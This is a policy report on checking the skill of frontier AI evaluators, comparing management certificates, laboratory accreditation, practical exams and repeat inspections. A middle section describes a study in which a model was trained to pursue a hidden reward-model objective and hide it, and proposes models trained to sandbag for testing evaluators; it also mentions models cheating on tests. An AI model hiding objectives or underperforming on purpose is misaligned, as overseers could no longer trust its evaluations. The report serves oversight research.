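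An investigation into the cause of an incident would be much more useful than knowing only that it happened. If a developer's procedure required a second person to check the network settings, and staff had skipped that check for months without an auditor noticing, this would count against the audit. If the procedure never mentioned network settings, the certifier should have to explain why it accepted the risk assessment. If the testing team was outside the certificate's scope, the incident would not be evidence about the audit, but it would be a good reason to ask why the developer had left that team out.

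### How holders describe their certificates

Companies that announce certificates often combine an accurate description with one that is too broad. Perforce (2026), a software company, correctly described ISO/IEC 42001 as a standard about how an organisation manages AI, but in the same sentence it announced that several of its "AI products and features" had obtained the certification. It then listed seven of them, including a feature for creating diagrams. The list could help readers see what the audit covered, but an announcement that seven products had passed a test would look the same.

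Keyfactor (2026), a security company, named its certifier, A-LIGN, and explained that the certificate recognised its management system. It then said the certificate gives customers confidence that Keyfactor develops and uses AI with "security and ethics at the core". An audit of a management system is some evidence for this, but the claim goes well beyond having a set of working procedures.

Accreditation bodies, like marketing departments, can overstate what the standard does. When UKAS, the British accreditation body, announced BSI's accreditation, it carefully explained what accreditation confirms about a certifier. But it also described ISO/IEC 42001 as a framework for governing AI responsibly, "ensuring that systems are safe". The standard requires an organisation to assess and treat risks, but no management standard can ensure that the resulting system is safe. A busy procurement officer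 could understandably make the same mistake.

Reports about a certificate can also overstate its scope. Emirates 24/7's *DIFC becomes first financial centre to achieve ISO/IEC 42001:2023 for AI governance* reports that a certificate held by Dubai's international financial centre covers an "ecosystem" of more than 10,000 registered companies. Auditing each company for one day would take more than 10,000 auditor days, so the auditors presumably examined how the centre itself manages AI. A customer of one of those companies could easily think that the company had been audited too.

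Snowflake, a data company that holds a certificate, describes certification more carefully in its Korean-language guide, *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 설명*. The guide says that certification doesn't answer every technical question but can reduce uncertainty about whether an organisation has formal AI governance, regular audits and management oversight. Snowflake also gives customers access to evidence from its audit. But the guide also calls the certificate evidence of a commitment to transparent and reliable "AI safety practices", a phrase that a frontier evaluator's clients would probably take to include testing.

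None of these companies is a frontier model evaluator, and their announcements are evidence only of what sellers claim. Sceptical buyers may discount those claims. Researchers could test how buyers respond by showing procurement staff the same capability report with no credential, with an ISO/IEC 42001 logo, or with an accreditation for the specific test, then asking how likely the result was to be correct. If the ISO/IEC 42001 logo raised confidence almost as much as the accreditation did, readers would be treating a management certificate as a testing credential.

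### A certifier that sells the test separately

BSI, a leading certifier for ISO/IEC 42001, now offers a performance test as a service separate from its existing certification. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes three schemes that BSI announced in October 2026.

| BSI service | What BSI examines |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | How an organisation manages AI |
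| Performance assessment for large language models | How well a finished application, such as a chatbot, performs |
| AI risk management assessment | How an organisation identifies and controls the risks of one product |
| Biometric AI assessment | Whether a high-risk biometric system is ready for assessment under EU law |

In its performance assessment, BSI can measure whether an application's answers are correct, relevant and consistent with the facts, how toxic they are, and how well the application summarises. The customer gets an independent evaluation of the results. BSI tests the finished application because the customer's data, prompts and safeguards can change how the underlying model behaves.

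BSI offers this test to organisations that hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which suggests that the certification audit does not establish how well an AI system performs. But BSI earns more by selling both services, so its product range is not neutral evidence.

The new test is still far from a dangerous capability evaluation. A chatbot could do well on correctness, toxicity and summarising even if its underlying model could break into a company's network. Testing the finished application makes sense for a bank that wants to know whether its customer-service chatbot works, but an evaluator worried about misuse would also want to test the model without its safeguards. A developer that presented BSI's performance results as proof of safety would be making a similar mistake to one that presented its management certificate that way, although the performance results would at least come from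 testing the application.

The schemes might help clear up this confusion, but they could also add to it. Customers who pass the product risk assessment receive a certificate and the BSI Mark of Trust, even though the scheme assesses how they manage a product's risks. A reader could then see BSI's name beside a management system, a product's risk controls or a set of test scores. Biometric Update sensibly suggests that buyers ask what the assessor examined, against which requirements, who did the work and who will recognise the result.

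### Would clearer labels be enough?

A certifier could reply that none of this is a fault in the certificate. Certificates include a scope and a notice about labelling, and certifiers can act against clients who misuse their marks. On this view, a reader who treats a certificate as a test report is mistaken, and the remedy is to enforce the rules and teach people to read scopes.

It is reasonable to expect professional buyers to read a certificate before relying on it, and AWS's list of services shows how useful a specific scope can be. It would be unfair to dismiss a standard because some press releases exaggerate. People also misread nutritional labels, but they would know less without them.

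But a scope statement mainly helps buyers understand which activities the auditor looked at, and does much less to prevent them from misunderstanding what the auditor did there. Suppose an evaluator's certificate has the scope "the management of dangerous capability evaluations for frontier AI models". This wording is accurate and specific enough to satisfy a buyer who has learned to check scopes, but it also makes the certificate sound more like a judgement on the evaluations than a vague scope would.

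Marking rules are strongest where a logo appears on a product or a test report, but the announcements above make their claims in ordinary sentences. A certifier can ask a client to correct a misleading statement, but it may not want to upset a paying client over a phrase such as "AI products and features", which the client could defend as a description of scope. Misled readers are also unlikely to complain, because they don't know they have misunderstood.

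Companies that sell assurance also benefit when readers take a certificate to mean more than it does. Biometric Update reports that BSI cites research in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation had validated them. "Validated" could mean that someone tested the tool or that someone audited the company behind it. A certifier that gains customers from this demand shares some of the blame when readers confuse the two.

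A plain statement beside every mention of the certificate would do more to prevent false assurance than another notice about logos. An evaluator might write, "The auditors examined how we manage our work. They did not repeat our tests or check whether our results are correct." If the auditors did repeat some tests, the evaluator could say which ones. The statement would be easy to add, and an evaluator's reluctance to use it would be informative.

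## Would accreditation as a testing laboratory show technical skill?

An evaluator that wants outsiders to examine its tests as well as its management could apply for accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing and calibration laboratories. An assessor would then have to judge whether the evaluator's staff can carry out a particular test and whether the test method is sound.

### What ISO/IEC 17025 adds to a management system

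Clause 8 of ISO/IEC 17025 covers document control, internal audits, corrective action and management reviews, which would be familiar to a management-system auditor. A laboratory can use an existing ISO 9001 system to meet most of the clause. The earlier clauses deal with the laboratory work itself, and four of them are especially relevant to capability testing.

| Clause | What the laboratory must do | What this could mean for a capability test |
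|---|---|---|
| 6.2, personnel | Define the competence each job needs, authorise people to do it and monitor them | Record who may build a harness, run a simulated attack or decide that a model cheated, and on what evidence |
| 7.2, methods | Validate any method it designed itself or changed | Find out how far the score moves when the prompts or tools change |
| 7.6, uncertainty | Identify what makes a result uncertain and evaluate it | Account for chance, marking errors and weak elicitation |
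| 7.7, validity of results | Monitor its own results and, where possible, compare them with other laboratories' | Retest an old model, or test the same model as another evaluator |

Clause 7.2 would take the most work to meet. A water laboratory can usually adopt a published method and show that it can perform the method properly. Evaluators design most of their dangerous-capability tests themselves, so they would have to validate them too. One validation technique suggested in the standard is to vary the test conditions and see whether the result holds. An evaluator that had varied its harness would probably have noticed the kind of memory problem that OpenAI found in ARC-AGI-3.

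### What ISO and the accreditors say about ISO 9001

Laboratories were getting ISO 9001 certificates long before anyone tested language models, so accreditors have often had to explain how certification differs from accreditation. Until they merged in January 2026, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) was the global association for laboratory accreditation, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) was its counterpart for certification.

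ILAC (2016) explained in a brochure for governments that an ISO 9001 certificate shows a laboratory has a quality management system but "does not address technical competence". ILAC's *Securing testing, measurement or calibration services* (2018) gave buyers the same advice. Even when the certifier is accredited, the certificate alone is not evidence that a laboratory can produce accurate and reliable results.

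ISO, ILAC and the IAF also issued a narrower joint statement. According to UKAS's *Updated ISO/IEC 17025 Communiqué*, customers kept asking accredited laboratories to get ISO 9001 certificates as well. The statement reassured those customers that a laboratory meeting ISO/IEC 17025 already meets the technical and management requirements for delivering valid results. The three organisations first signed it in 2005 and revised it in 2009 and 2017, as NIST's *Joint ISO-ILAC-IAF Communique on 17025* (2010) records. It doesn't say that ISO 9001 is insufficient, so ILAC's brochures are the source to cite for that claim.

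ILAC's members accredited laboratories, so they had an interest in the distinction, but their reasoning is easy to check. ISO 9001 applies to any organisation, so it can't contain much guidance on validating a laboratory test. None of these statements mentions ISO/IEC 42001, but the same argument applies to it, because it covers organisations that use AI for any purpose and has no detailed rules for validating a capability test.

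### How an assessor works

The evaluator first chooses the tests it wants the accreditation to cover. According to *Testing Laboratories*, a guide from the American accreditation body IAS, the accreditation body reviews the evaluator's documents, picks assessors with the right technical background and sends them to examine the work. The assessors interview staff, read past reports and watch people carry out tests. ILAC's list of what they examine includes whether the methods are valid and appropriate and whether the laboratory has worked out its uncertainty properly.

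An AIMS auditor may also watch a test, but mainly to see whether staff follow the procedure. A laboratory assessor has to judge whether the procedure is any good. If a tester gives a model 10 million tokens per attempt, the assessor can ask why she chose that limit and what happened when she tried a higher one. A tester who has only memorised the procedure would struggle to answer.

ILAC's suggested wording for accreditation certificates refers to "technical competence for a defined scope". An evaluator accredited to test models for hacking ability would therefore not be accredited to test them on pathogens, even if the same people ran both tests.

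### A scope entry for a cyber test

Suppose an evaluator has built a simulated company network like UK AISI's and wants accreditation for testing whether models can take it over. Its scope entry might look like this.

| Part of the entry | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Item tested | Language models that can use software tools |
| Characteristic measured | Share of attempts in which the model takes over the simulated network without human help |
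| Method | In-house method CYB-04, version 3: a 32-step attack on a network with no human defenders |
| Conditions | At least 30 attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens; harness version and active safeguards recorded |
| Reported result | Success rate with a 95% confidence interval |
| Outside the scope | Attacks on defended networks; any opinion on whether a model is safe to release |

The evaluator would have to justify almost every line. It would need records showing why it trusts each staff member with each task. Someone who can run the simulation reliably may be poor at spotting a model that has cheated, so the evaluator should authorise people for the two jobs separately.

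To validate the method, the evaluator could ask experienced penetration testers to attack the network and confirm that the 32 steps are realistic and possible. It could then run several models, changing the prompts, tools and token limit one at a time. If a model succeeded in 40% of attempts with one harness and 70% with another, the evaluator would have to explain which harness the method uses and why. Choosing the weaker harness because it is cheaper would be hard to defend in a test for dangerous capabilities.

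It would also need a reason for making 30 attempts. If a model's true success rate is 10%, the chance that it fails all 30 is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so the test would nearly always catch it. If the rate is 1%, that chance rises to about 74%, and the test would often miss the model. If an attacker could easily make hundreds of attempts, an assessor should ask whether 30 is enough.

The confidence interval shows how much the score might change if the evaluator repeated the same test, but not how much higher it might be with better elicitation. In ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra, the choice of harness changed the score far more than chance would explain. The evaluator should estimate the elicitation error from its validation work or, if it can't, report the success rate as a minimum.

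To check its results over time, the evaluator could keep a copy of an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) and test it every three months. The model doesn't change, so a clear shift in its score would mean that something in the test had changed. The assessor would also look at the facilities, which for this test means confirming that a model can't reach the real internet.

### How NIST accredits security laboratories

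This kind of accreditation already exists in software testing. NIST's National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP) accredits, among other things, laboratories that check cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data, against a US federal standard. *NVLAP Cryptographic and Security Testing* (Moore, Trapnell and colleagues, 2022) sets out the rules, and its main clauses follow the numbering of ISO/IEC 17025.

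NVLAP requires a laboratory to have at least two staff who have each passed an exam covering subjects such as physical security, authentication and algorithms. A laboratory registers its candidates by email, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Validation Program (CVP) Certification Exam Information* (2016), and an outside organisation runs the exam. Certified testers must retake it every four years. A trainee may carry out a test only if a certified tester is present and takes responsibility for the results.

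Two or more assessors then typically spend two to three days at the laboratory. They can question the staff as a group, watch them use the testing tools and see how knowledge is shared across the team. This would be useful in assessing AI evaluators, since a team may appear to understand a test when only one member does.

The laboratory must also test a sample module whose faults NIST knows about. Its design or documents may be deliberately incomplete or break the rules, and the laboratory has to find the problems, identify the requirements they violate and write a full report. Moore and colleagues placed this exercise after the first visit, but NIST's *Cryptographic and Security Testing LAP*, updated in 2025, requires laboratories to pass it before NIST schedules the visit.

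The checks continue after accreditation. Laboratories must submit at least two test reports a year, and government reviewers give penalty points for the problems they find. A laboratory must stay below 12 points over two years or, under the 2022 rules, be suspended from this type of testing. NVLAP may also suspend a laboratory that loses key staff without replacing them quickly. Accreditors should likewise consider suspending an evaluation team whose only virologist has left.

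The cryptographic programme has a big advantage over AI evaluation because NIST provides the testing tools and published standards set out what a module must do. For many algorithms, a given key and message have one correct output. Moore and colleagues can therefore define "traceability" as a link from each test to a written requirement. AI evaluation has no standard for how often a model should be able to take over a simulated network. The programme is good evidence that an accreditor can examine people's skill at software testing, but it doesn't show that anyone could write equally clear requirements for dangerous capabilities.

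Penetration testing may be a closer comparison, because a tester searches for weaknesses without knowing how many there are. IAS accredits laboratories for this work, using references such as the OWASP Top 10, a list of common security risks in web applications. An assessor can check that a laboratory searches competently for the weaknesses on the list, but can't be sure that it would find an unusual one. An assessor would face the same limit with elicitation, so accreditation could show only that an evaluator searches well.

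### Obstacles to accrediting capability tests

A laboratory that measures lead in water can check its accuracy by buying a sample with a known amount of lead. Evaluators can't do the same for a new frontier model's hacking ability, because nobody knows the true value. ISO/IEC 17025 partly allows for this by letting laboratories rely on agreed methods and comparisons when they can't trace a result to standard units of measurement. For example, several evaluators could test the same open-weight model and agree on a reference score. Comparing each evaluator's result with that score would reveal a broken set-up, but it would be weaker evidence of how well an evaluator handles a new model that cheats in a way the old one never did.

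Critics could also argue that the field moves too quickly. NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a standard on AI testing said that the field was developing too rapidly for a standard to set specific technical rules. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a non-profit supported by AI companies, told NIST that the capabilities and risks of general-purpose models are hard to specify in advance. It contrasted these models with one that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays, whose inputs and outputs are tightly limited.

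These objections are strong against a fixed standard for deciding whether a model is safe, but weaker against accrediting a single test, because the scope entry only has to specify what the evaluator measures. An assessor can check whether an evaluator runs a network simulation properly without first listing everything a model might do.

A new harness could make the accredited version of a test method obsolete within months, and the evaluator can't wait for another assessment each time the method changes. Accreditation bodies already offer a flexible scope, which lets a laboratory change its methods within limits set by the accreditation body.

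| | Fixed scope | Flexible scope |
|---|---|---|
| What the entry names | Method CYB-04, version 3 | In-house tests of models' ability to attack simulated networks |
| When a better harness appears | The evaluator asks for a change to its scope | The evaluator validates the new version and starts using it |
| When the accreditor examines the change | Before accredited use | At a later assessment |
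| What a reader should look up | The published scope | The published scope and the evaluator's current list of methods |

With a flexible scope, the accreditor has to assess whether the evaluator can develop and validate new methods as well as run existing ones. That is arguably a better test of skill for this field. But the evaluator could validate a new method badly and issue accredited results for months before an assessor notices. The accreditor could reduce this risk by keeping the limits narrow at first. It might allow a new harness for the same network without a new assessment, but require one for a test of attacks on power stations.

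### Comparing results between evaluators

Clause 7.7 requires laboratories to compare results with one another where possible, but only a few organisations test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, and developers don't give all of them the same access. Government institutes have begun to make such comparisons. In November 2024, the International Network's members, led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes, jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for academic knowledge, invented answers and performance in different languages. They found that small differences in method could affect the results, as could techniques companies use to make a model run more efficiently.

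In a later exercise, in 2025, more institutes tested AI agents, including on cyber tasks. They were mainly studying how to run such tests, not measuring the models or ranking each other. The exercises are evidence that comparisons are possible and can expose problems in a test, but they don't show which institute is the most accurate.

A formal comparison would need a rule for deciding when two results disagree. Proficiency testing schemes often use a number called *E*ₙ, the difference between two results divided by their combined uncertainty:

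*E*ₙ = (*x*₁ − *x*₂) / √(*U*₁² + *U*₂²)

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the results, and *U*₁ and *U*₂ are their uncertainties at about 95% confidence. A value between −1 and 1 means the results are compatible. Suppose evaluator A sees 18 successes in 30 attempts (60%) and evaluator B sees 6 in 30 (20%). Their uncertainties are about 18 and 15 percentage points, which combine to 23. The 40-point difference gives an *E*ₙ of about 1.7, so chance is an unlikely explanation and the two evaluators probably did something differently.

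In a chemistry laboratory, a result that is too high is as suspicious as one that is too low. But in a capability test, if the higher-scoring evaluator's successes are genuine, they prove that the model can carry out the attack, and the lower-scoring evaluator has probably failed to get the model's best performance. A scheme that compared evaluators with the average could therefore mark down the one that was best at elicitation. If four evaluators reported 20%, 22%, 25% and 60%, the last would look like an outlier. The organisers should first check the transcripts for cheating and, if they find none, treat 60% as the score the others should have reached.

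### Finding assessors who know the subject

An accreditation body needs assessors who can recognise a weak capability test, and most people with that experience work for evaluators or developers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the pool of qualified evaluators as small and heavily overlapping with the staff of frontier companies. It warns that people who share social circles and ideas about AI risk may not examine each other's work critically enough. Assessors might also be too harsh on their employer's rivals or too lenient on an evaluator they hope to work for.

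Accreditors could borrow specialists from government. In the cryptographic programme, the government body that reviews the reports also builds the faulty sample module that laboratories must test. CAISI and NVLAP are both part of NIST, so the United States already has model testers and accreditation specialists in the same agency. Accreditors would still need biologists and penetration testers. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that biological assessments involve scientists with advanced degrees and hands-on laboratory experience.

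The shortage is a good reason to begin with one or two kinds of test. Cyber tests seem the easiest to start with, because accreditors already know how to assess security laboratories. Accrediting an evaluator for biological tests with only a software specialist on the assessment team would repeat the main weakness of the management-system audit.

### Which AI tests are already accredited

Some laboratories are already accredited to test systems that use AI. iBeta, an American laboratory accredited by NVLAP, tests whether photographs or masks can fool face-recognition systems, many of which use machine learning. This is a good precedent for testing a model against an attacker, but whether a mask can fool a face-recognition system is a much narrower question than whether a general-purpose model could help someone attack a company.

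No accreditation body appears to have announced an accreditation for a dangerous capability test by late 2026. IAS lists programmes for cybersecurity and penetration testing but none for testing AI models. It does invite laboratories to ask about programmes it doesn't list. Other bodies have their own directories, and one may have accredited a laboratory for ordinary quality tests of AI software, such as accuracy on a set of images. Kalkar and colleagues call the accreditation arrangements around independent AI evaluation "nascent".

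In 2026, a lack of accreditation is not a sign of poor work by evaluators such as METR and UK AISI, because nobody seems to offer the credential. If an evaluator claims to be "ISO/IEC 17025 accredited for AI safety", readers should check the scope of the accreditation, because the accredited tests might have nothing to do with dangerous capabilities.

### A sound method for a poor question

Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 could also give false assurance. In the standard, validating a method means confirming that it is good enough for a specified use. An evaluator that specifies an easy use can validate its method properly and still tell readers little about how dangerous the model is.

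Suppose an evaluator tests a model with 200 multiple-choice questions about viruses, keeps the questions private, repeats the test, calculates the uncertainty correctly and gets the same score as two other laboratories. The method is valid for measuring how well a model answers questions about viruses, and an accreditor could reasonably approve it. But a model that scores 60% might be much better at working out why someone's cell cultures keep dying than a model that scores 90%. A government that used the accredited score to decide whether a model could help a terrorist would be relying on a test that doesn't measure this practical skill.

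Accreditation might make this mistake more convincing. A management-system certification mark must not appear on test reports, whereas an accredited laboratory can usually put its accreditation mark on reports of tests within its scope. A reader who has learned to distrust management certificates could see the accreditation mark and be less cautious.

Accreditation could also influence which tests evaluators run. NIST defines testing as a strictly specified and repeatable procedure. It treats testing as only one way of evaluating AI and notes that some objectives can't be turned into testable criteria. A fixed set of questions fits this definition much better than an expert spending two weeks looking for an attack nobody has thought of. If buyers insist on accredited results, evaluators may use more fixed question sets and spend less time on expert searches, even when the searches would reveal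 more.

An assessor has some grounds to object, because the method has to suit its stated use and the laboratory has to agree with its customer on what to test. The accreditor could refuse a scope entry called "biological weapons risk" for a multiple-choice test and insist on "knowledge of virology, multiple choice". Kalkar and colleagues similarly recommend limiting each finding to the version, uses and conditions examined.

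Accreditation also does not show that the evaluator is independent of the developer. In NIST's cryptographic programme, a laboratory may belong to the company that made the product, provided that it is organisationally separate and its testers did not help design the product. A frontier developer could in principle get its own testing team accredited for the same network test as an outside evaluator. The accreditation would be equally good evidence that both teams can run the test, but the developer's team could be under pressure to meet a release date, and a reader would want to know that.

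## How else can an evaluator's skill be checked?

Accreditors may need years to write scopes for dangerous capability tests and find assessors who understand those tests. There are more direct ways to check an evaluator's skill, and most have a precedent in another field or have been piloted in AI.

### Examining the people who run the tests

A company can hire an ISO/IEC 27001 auditor to check whether it manages information security well, and a penetration tester to check whether someone can break into its network. Few buyers confuse the two, partly because penetration testers have their own qualifications.

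In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, runs a scheme called CHECK that approves companies to test the networks of public bodies and critical infrastructure. NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) requires everyone on a test team to have security clearance and a professional title from the UK Cyber Security Council. Team members need the title at "Practitioner" level, and team leaders need at least the higher "Principal" level.

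A tester has to pass a recognised technical exam every three years to keep the title, according to CREST's *NCSC (CHECK)*. CREST, an industry body, offers some of these exams, and a competitor offers others that the NCSC accepts as equivalent, according to The Cyber Scheme's *Becoming a CHECK Provider*. In the practical part of such an exam, candidates have a limited time to find and exploit the weaknesses in computers that the examiners have prepared. The examiners know the weaknesses, so they can tell what a candidate missed.

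Team leaders qualify separately for infrastructure and for web applications. Someone who has passed only the web exam can't lead a test of a company's internal network. An exam for model evaluators should similarly distinguish between, say, hacking and pathogens.

CREST cautions that a pass "merely demonstrates technical competence" and does not by itself qualify anyone for a CHECK role. A management-system certificate does not establish technical competence, so even such limited evidence would be useful for model evaluators.

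An exam for them could rely on faults that the examiners had planted.

| Exercise | Skill it tests | How the examiners know the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Find out why a model scores badly in a supplied harness | Elicitation | They broke the harness and know the score when it works |
| Read 50 transcripts and pick out the cheating | Checking whether a score is genuine | They chose or wrote the transcripts |
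| Inspect a test environment before a hacking evaluation | Containment | They left one route open to the internet |
| Write a conclusion from ten attempts with three successes | Drawing conclusions | They know which claims the data can support |

Marking would be harder than in penetration testing, because a candidate could repair the harness correctly and still see the model fail a few times by chance. The examiners should therefore mark the repair itself or allow more attempts. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that access can determine which methods an evaluator can use, so the examiners should also give every candidate the same access to the model.

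It would also be hard to agree on a syllabus. Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. This is a good reason not to test candidates on a single correct way to measure bioweapons risk. It is a weaker objection to the exercises in the table, because leaving open a route to the internet is a mistake whichever method the evaluator prefers.

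The Cyber Scheme's assessors hold team-leader qualifications themselves, but no equivalent exists yet for model evaluators. The founders of an exam for evaluators would therefore have to choose the first examiners based on their published work, and some of these examiners would be assessing their competitors' staff.

Three years is probably too long between exams in a field where a method can stop working within months. CHECK partly addresses this problem by requiring team leaders to attend at least two NCSC classes or events a year. Evaluators might need a short annual exam on new kinds of cheating and new harnesses, which would take a small organisation several working days per staff member.

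An exam also tests one person on a prepared problem. It wouldn't show whether a virologist and a software engineer can work together, or whether either would be as careful two days before a release.

### Giving the evaluator a model with a secret

A whole team can take a test of this kind. The organisers train a model to have an unusual trait, give it to the team without saying what the trait is, and see whether the team finds it. NIST tests cryptographic laboratories in a similar way, by giving them a faulty sample module.

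Anthropic tried this in 2025, in an exercise described by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train a language model with the help of a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. The researchers invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a language model on documents describing these biases and then trained it to exploit most of them. The resulting model's hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, even when this made its answers worse for the user. It also exploited biases left out of the second stage of training, which suggests it had learned a general aim rather than a list of habits. The researchers also trained it not to reveal the objective when asked.

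Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams could examine the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and its training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, attacking the model with unusual prompts and studying its internal workings. The fourth team could only send the model requests and read its answers, as an ordinary customer would, and did not find the objective.

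This result is good evidence that outsiders with enough access can find a planted objective, but weaker evidence that access made the difference. If access was irrelevant and one of the four teams was going to fail anyway, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with limited access. Access is still the most plausible explanation, because the successful teams used resources that the fourth team didn't have.

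Anthropic ran the exercise to study methods of investigation. To use it as a credential, organisers would have to give every candidate the same access, or the results would partly reflect what each candidate had been allowed to see. Some of the models should also have no planted trait, so that an evaluator that always reports something suspicious doesn't look better than it is. If each model has a 50% chance of containing a trait, someone who guesses will be right about all four models in a set of four one time in 16, and about all eight in a set of eight one time in 256.

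A test for dangerous capability evaluators would need to hide a capability rather than an objective. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, note that researchers have already trained models to hide specific capabilities. The organisers could take an open-weight model that repairs 60% of a set of faulty programs and train it to repair only 10% when prompted normally. They would then ask each evaluator what share of the programs the model can repair. An evaluator that answered 55% would have shown skill at elicitation, while one that answered 12% would have missed the hidden capability. Repairing programs is harmless, so a leaked model would do little damage.

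The main weakness of testing evaluators on models with planted traits is that a planted trait may not resemble a natural one. Training a model to hide an ability might leave traces that wouldn't appear in a model that hides one without being trained to, and an evaluator could learn to spot only those traces. The organisers would also have to train new models for every round, because evaluators talk to one another and would know which traits to look for.

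### NIST's blind data

NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), the programme that tests models on unseen data, also depends on secrecy, but of the data rather than the model. NIST (2026) describes two ways to take part. A data provider submits a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it, and learns how well leading models do the task. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data.

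NIST's AITE programme tests models, not evaluators. NIST runs the tests and calculates the scores, and *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* lists as a benefit that data providers don't have to conduct the evaluation themselves. A data provider could therefore receive a careful measurement without any skill at testing models, so taking part is no evidence of an evaluator's competence. NIST also says its reports are not endorsements of anyone's system.

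AITE also started with only three tests and results from one model. In all three tests the model analyses images, and the subjects are quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics data and events in videos. None measures a dangerous capability. NIST plans to expand the programme in four phases, perhaps to hundreds of tasks, but it warns against expecting scores on the current tests to carry over to new data.

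NIST could use the same infrastructure to test evaluators if it changed the rules. It could give several evaluators the same open-weight model and a few sample questions, let each build its own harness, and then run every harness on the same hidden questions. Large differences in the scores would then mostly come from elicitation. Evaluators would never see the hidden questions, so they couldn't inflate their scores by trying many prompts on them. This would also rule out differences in marking, which can affect comparisons of results that laboratories produce on their own premises.

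### Inspecting and repeating finished work

Evaluators know when they are taking an exam or investigating a sample model, and may assign their best people to the task. An inspector who reviews completed evaluations sees how the evaluators normally work.

CHECK already includes some of this. A company applying to join must provide two recent test reports written by its proposed team leader. Once it joins, its customer contracts must let it share its CHECK reports with the NCSC, and its technical lead is responsible for acting on the NCSC's feedback.

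Some of the rules for these reports would suit model evaluators well. If a customer asks for a test that the testing company knows is inappropriate, the company has to explain why and suggest an alternative. If the customer insists, the report must record both the advice and the customer's decision. Under this rule, an evaluator couldn't agree to assess bioweapons risk with multiple-choice questions without disclosing its objection. The report must also list any customer restrictions that affected the testing, which would help readers tell whether a model scored poorly because it was weak or because the evaluator had too little access.

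Reading a report may not reveal weak elicitation, though. Someone has to repeat the evaluation to find it. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a separate auditor with equivalent access repeat audits to check their quality. Repeating model tests this way would be the most direct check on a published result. If the second team gets a model to complete a simulated attack that the first team reported it couldn't, and the logs show no cheating, the first team missed something.

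The second team can be wrong too. If both teams use the same standard harness and it discards the model's memory, they will agree on a score that is too low. The inspector should ask the second team to repeat the original test, then try to beat the original score with its own methods. A slightly higher score proves little, since the second team may have been luckier.

Repeating a serious evaluation costs about as much as doing it the first time, so an inspector could afford to repeat only a sample. The developer would also have to keep the exact model versions that the first team tested, including any without safeguards, and let a second organisation use them. A developer that had received a reassuring result would have little reason to do this voluntarily.

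Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American public companies. The new body would set government-approved standards for frontier AI auditors, check whether they met them, and accredit those that did. It could also fine auditors or revoke their accreditation. A significant share of its board would come from outside the AI and auditing industries, to make it harder for industry to control the body. Several governments could appoint board members so that no single government controlled it.

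The power to revoke a credential is important because an exam only shows what someone could do on the day. If a certified evaluator later stops reading transcripts to save time and reports three inflated scores, an exam board might not find out for years. An oversight body that repeated one of the evaluations could act within months.

The body would also issue credentials or oversee whoever issued them. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme with a basic tier covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and specialty endorsements above it in areas such as capability evaluation, cybersecurity or biosecurity. A reader could then tell that an evaluator's staff had an endorsement in cybersecurity but not in biosecurity, which a general qualification in AI auditing would not show.

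Organisations could gain accreditation based on their credentialed staff and quality management systems. ISO 9001 certifiers already audit these systems, so nearly all the new evidence of technical skill would come from the staff credentials. If candidates could earn a biosecurity endorsement by attending a course, the programme would have the same weakness as the management certificate, but a more convincing name. A practical exam like CHECK's would make the programme much stronger.

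An oversight body with these powers would probably need new laws in several countries, which Brundage and colleagues expect to take time. Meanwhile, they want AI companies, insurers, investors and philanthropists to fund public reports on the quality of audits. The reports would cover whether published work contains enough detail for others to reproduce it, and whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Both checks could start now without anyone's permission, at least for tests of public models.

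### The conditions evaluators work under

The nearest thing evaluators have to a common standard is AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. As its full title, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, suggests, it deals mostly with the conditions under which evaluators work. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, has published an account of how it meets each part.

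| Subject in AEF-1 | What SecureBio does | What an unskilled evaluator could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Access and resources | Tests a version close to the one due for release, requests one without safety filters, and reports when access was insufficient | Use excellent access with a poor harness |
| Conflicts of interest | Discloses its funding and refuses payment that depends on the results | Make an honest mistake |
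| Analytic autonomy | Chooses its own methods and controls the analysis in its public reports | Freely choose a bad method |
| Transparent methods and results | Publishes the tests, tools, settings and model versions it used | Accurately describe a weak test |
| Sensitive information | Withholds dangerous details and indicates whether this affects the conclusions | Keep a badly written set of questions secret |

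An evaluator could meet every condition in the middle column and still make one attempt when it needed thirty. Meeting AEF-1 therefore doesn't show that an evaluator is skilled, but it makes skill easier for others to judge. For example, a statistician can criticise the number of attempts once it is published. The access conditions also give a skilled team the chance to do good work, and the fourth team in Anthropic's exercise may not have had that chance.

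Some of the practices SecureBio added to AEF-1 are better evidence of technical care. It keeps a set of tasks that it shares with nobody, and regularly checks whether models do worse on them than on its other tasks. A large gap could mean that the other tasks have leaked into the training data. SecureBio also puts marker text in its evaluations to help detect leaks, and publishes corrections when it finds errors. These practices are self-reported, and an outsider would need to see the results to confirm them.

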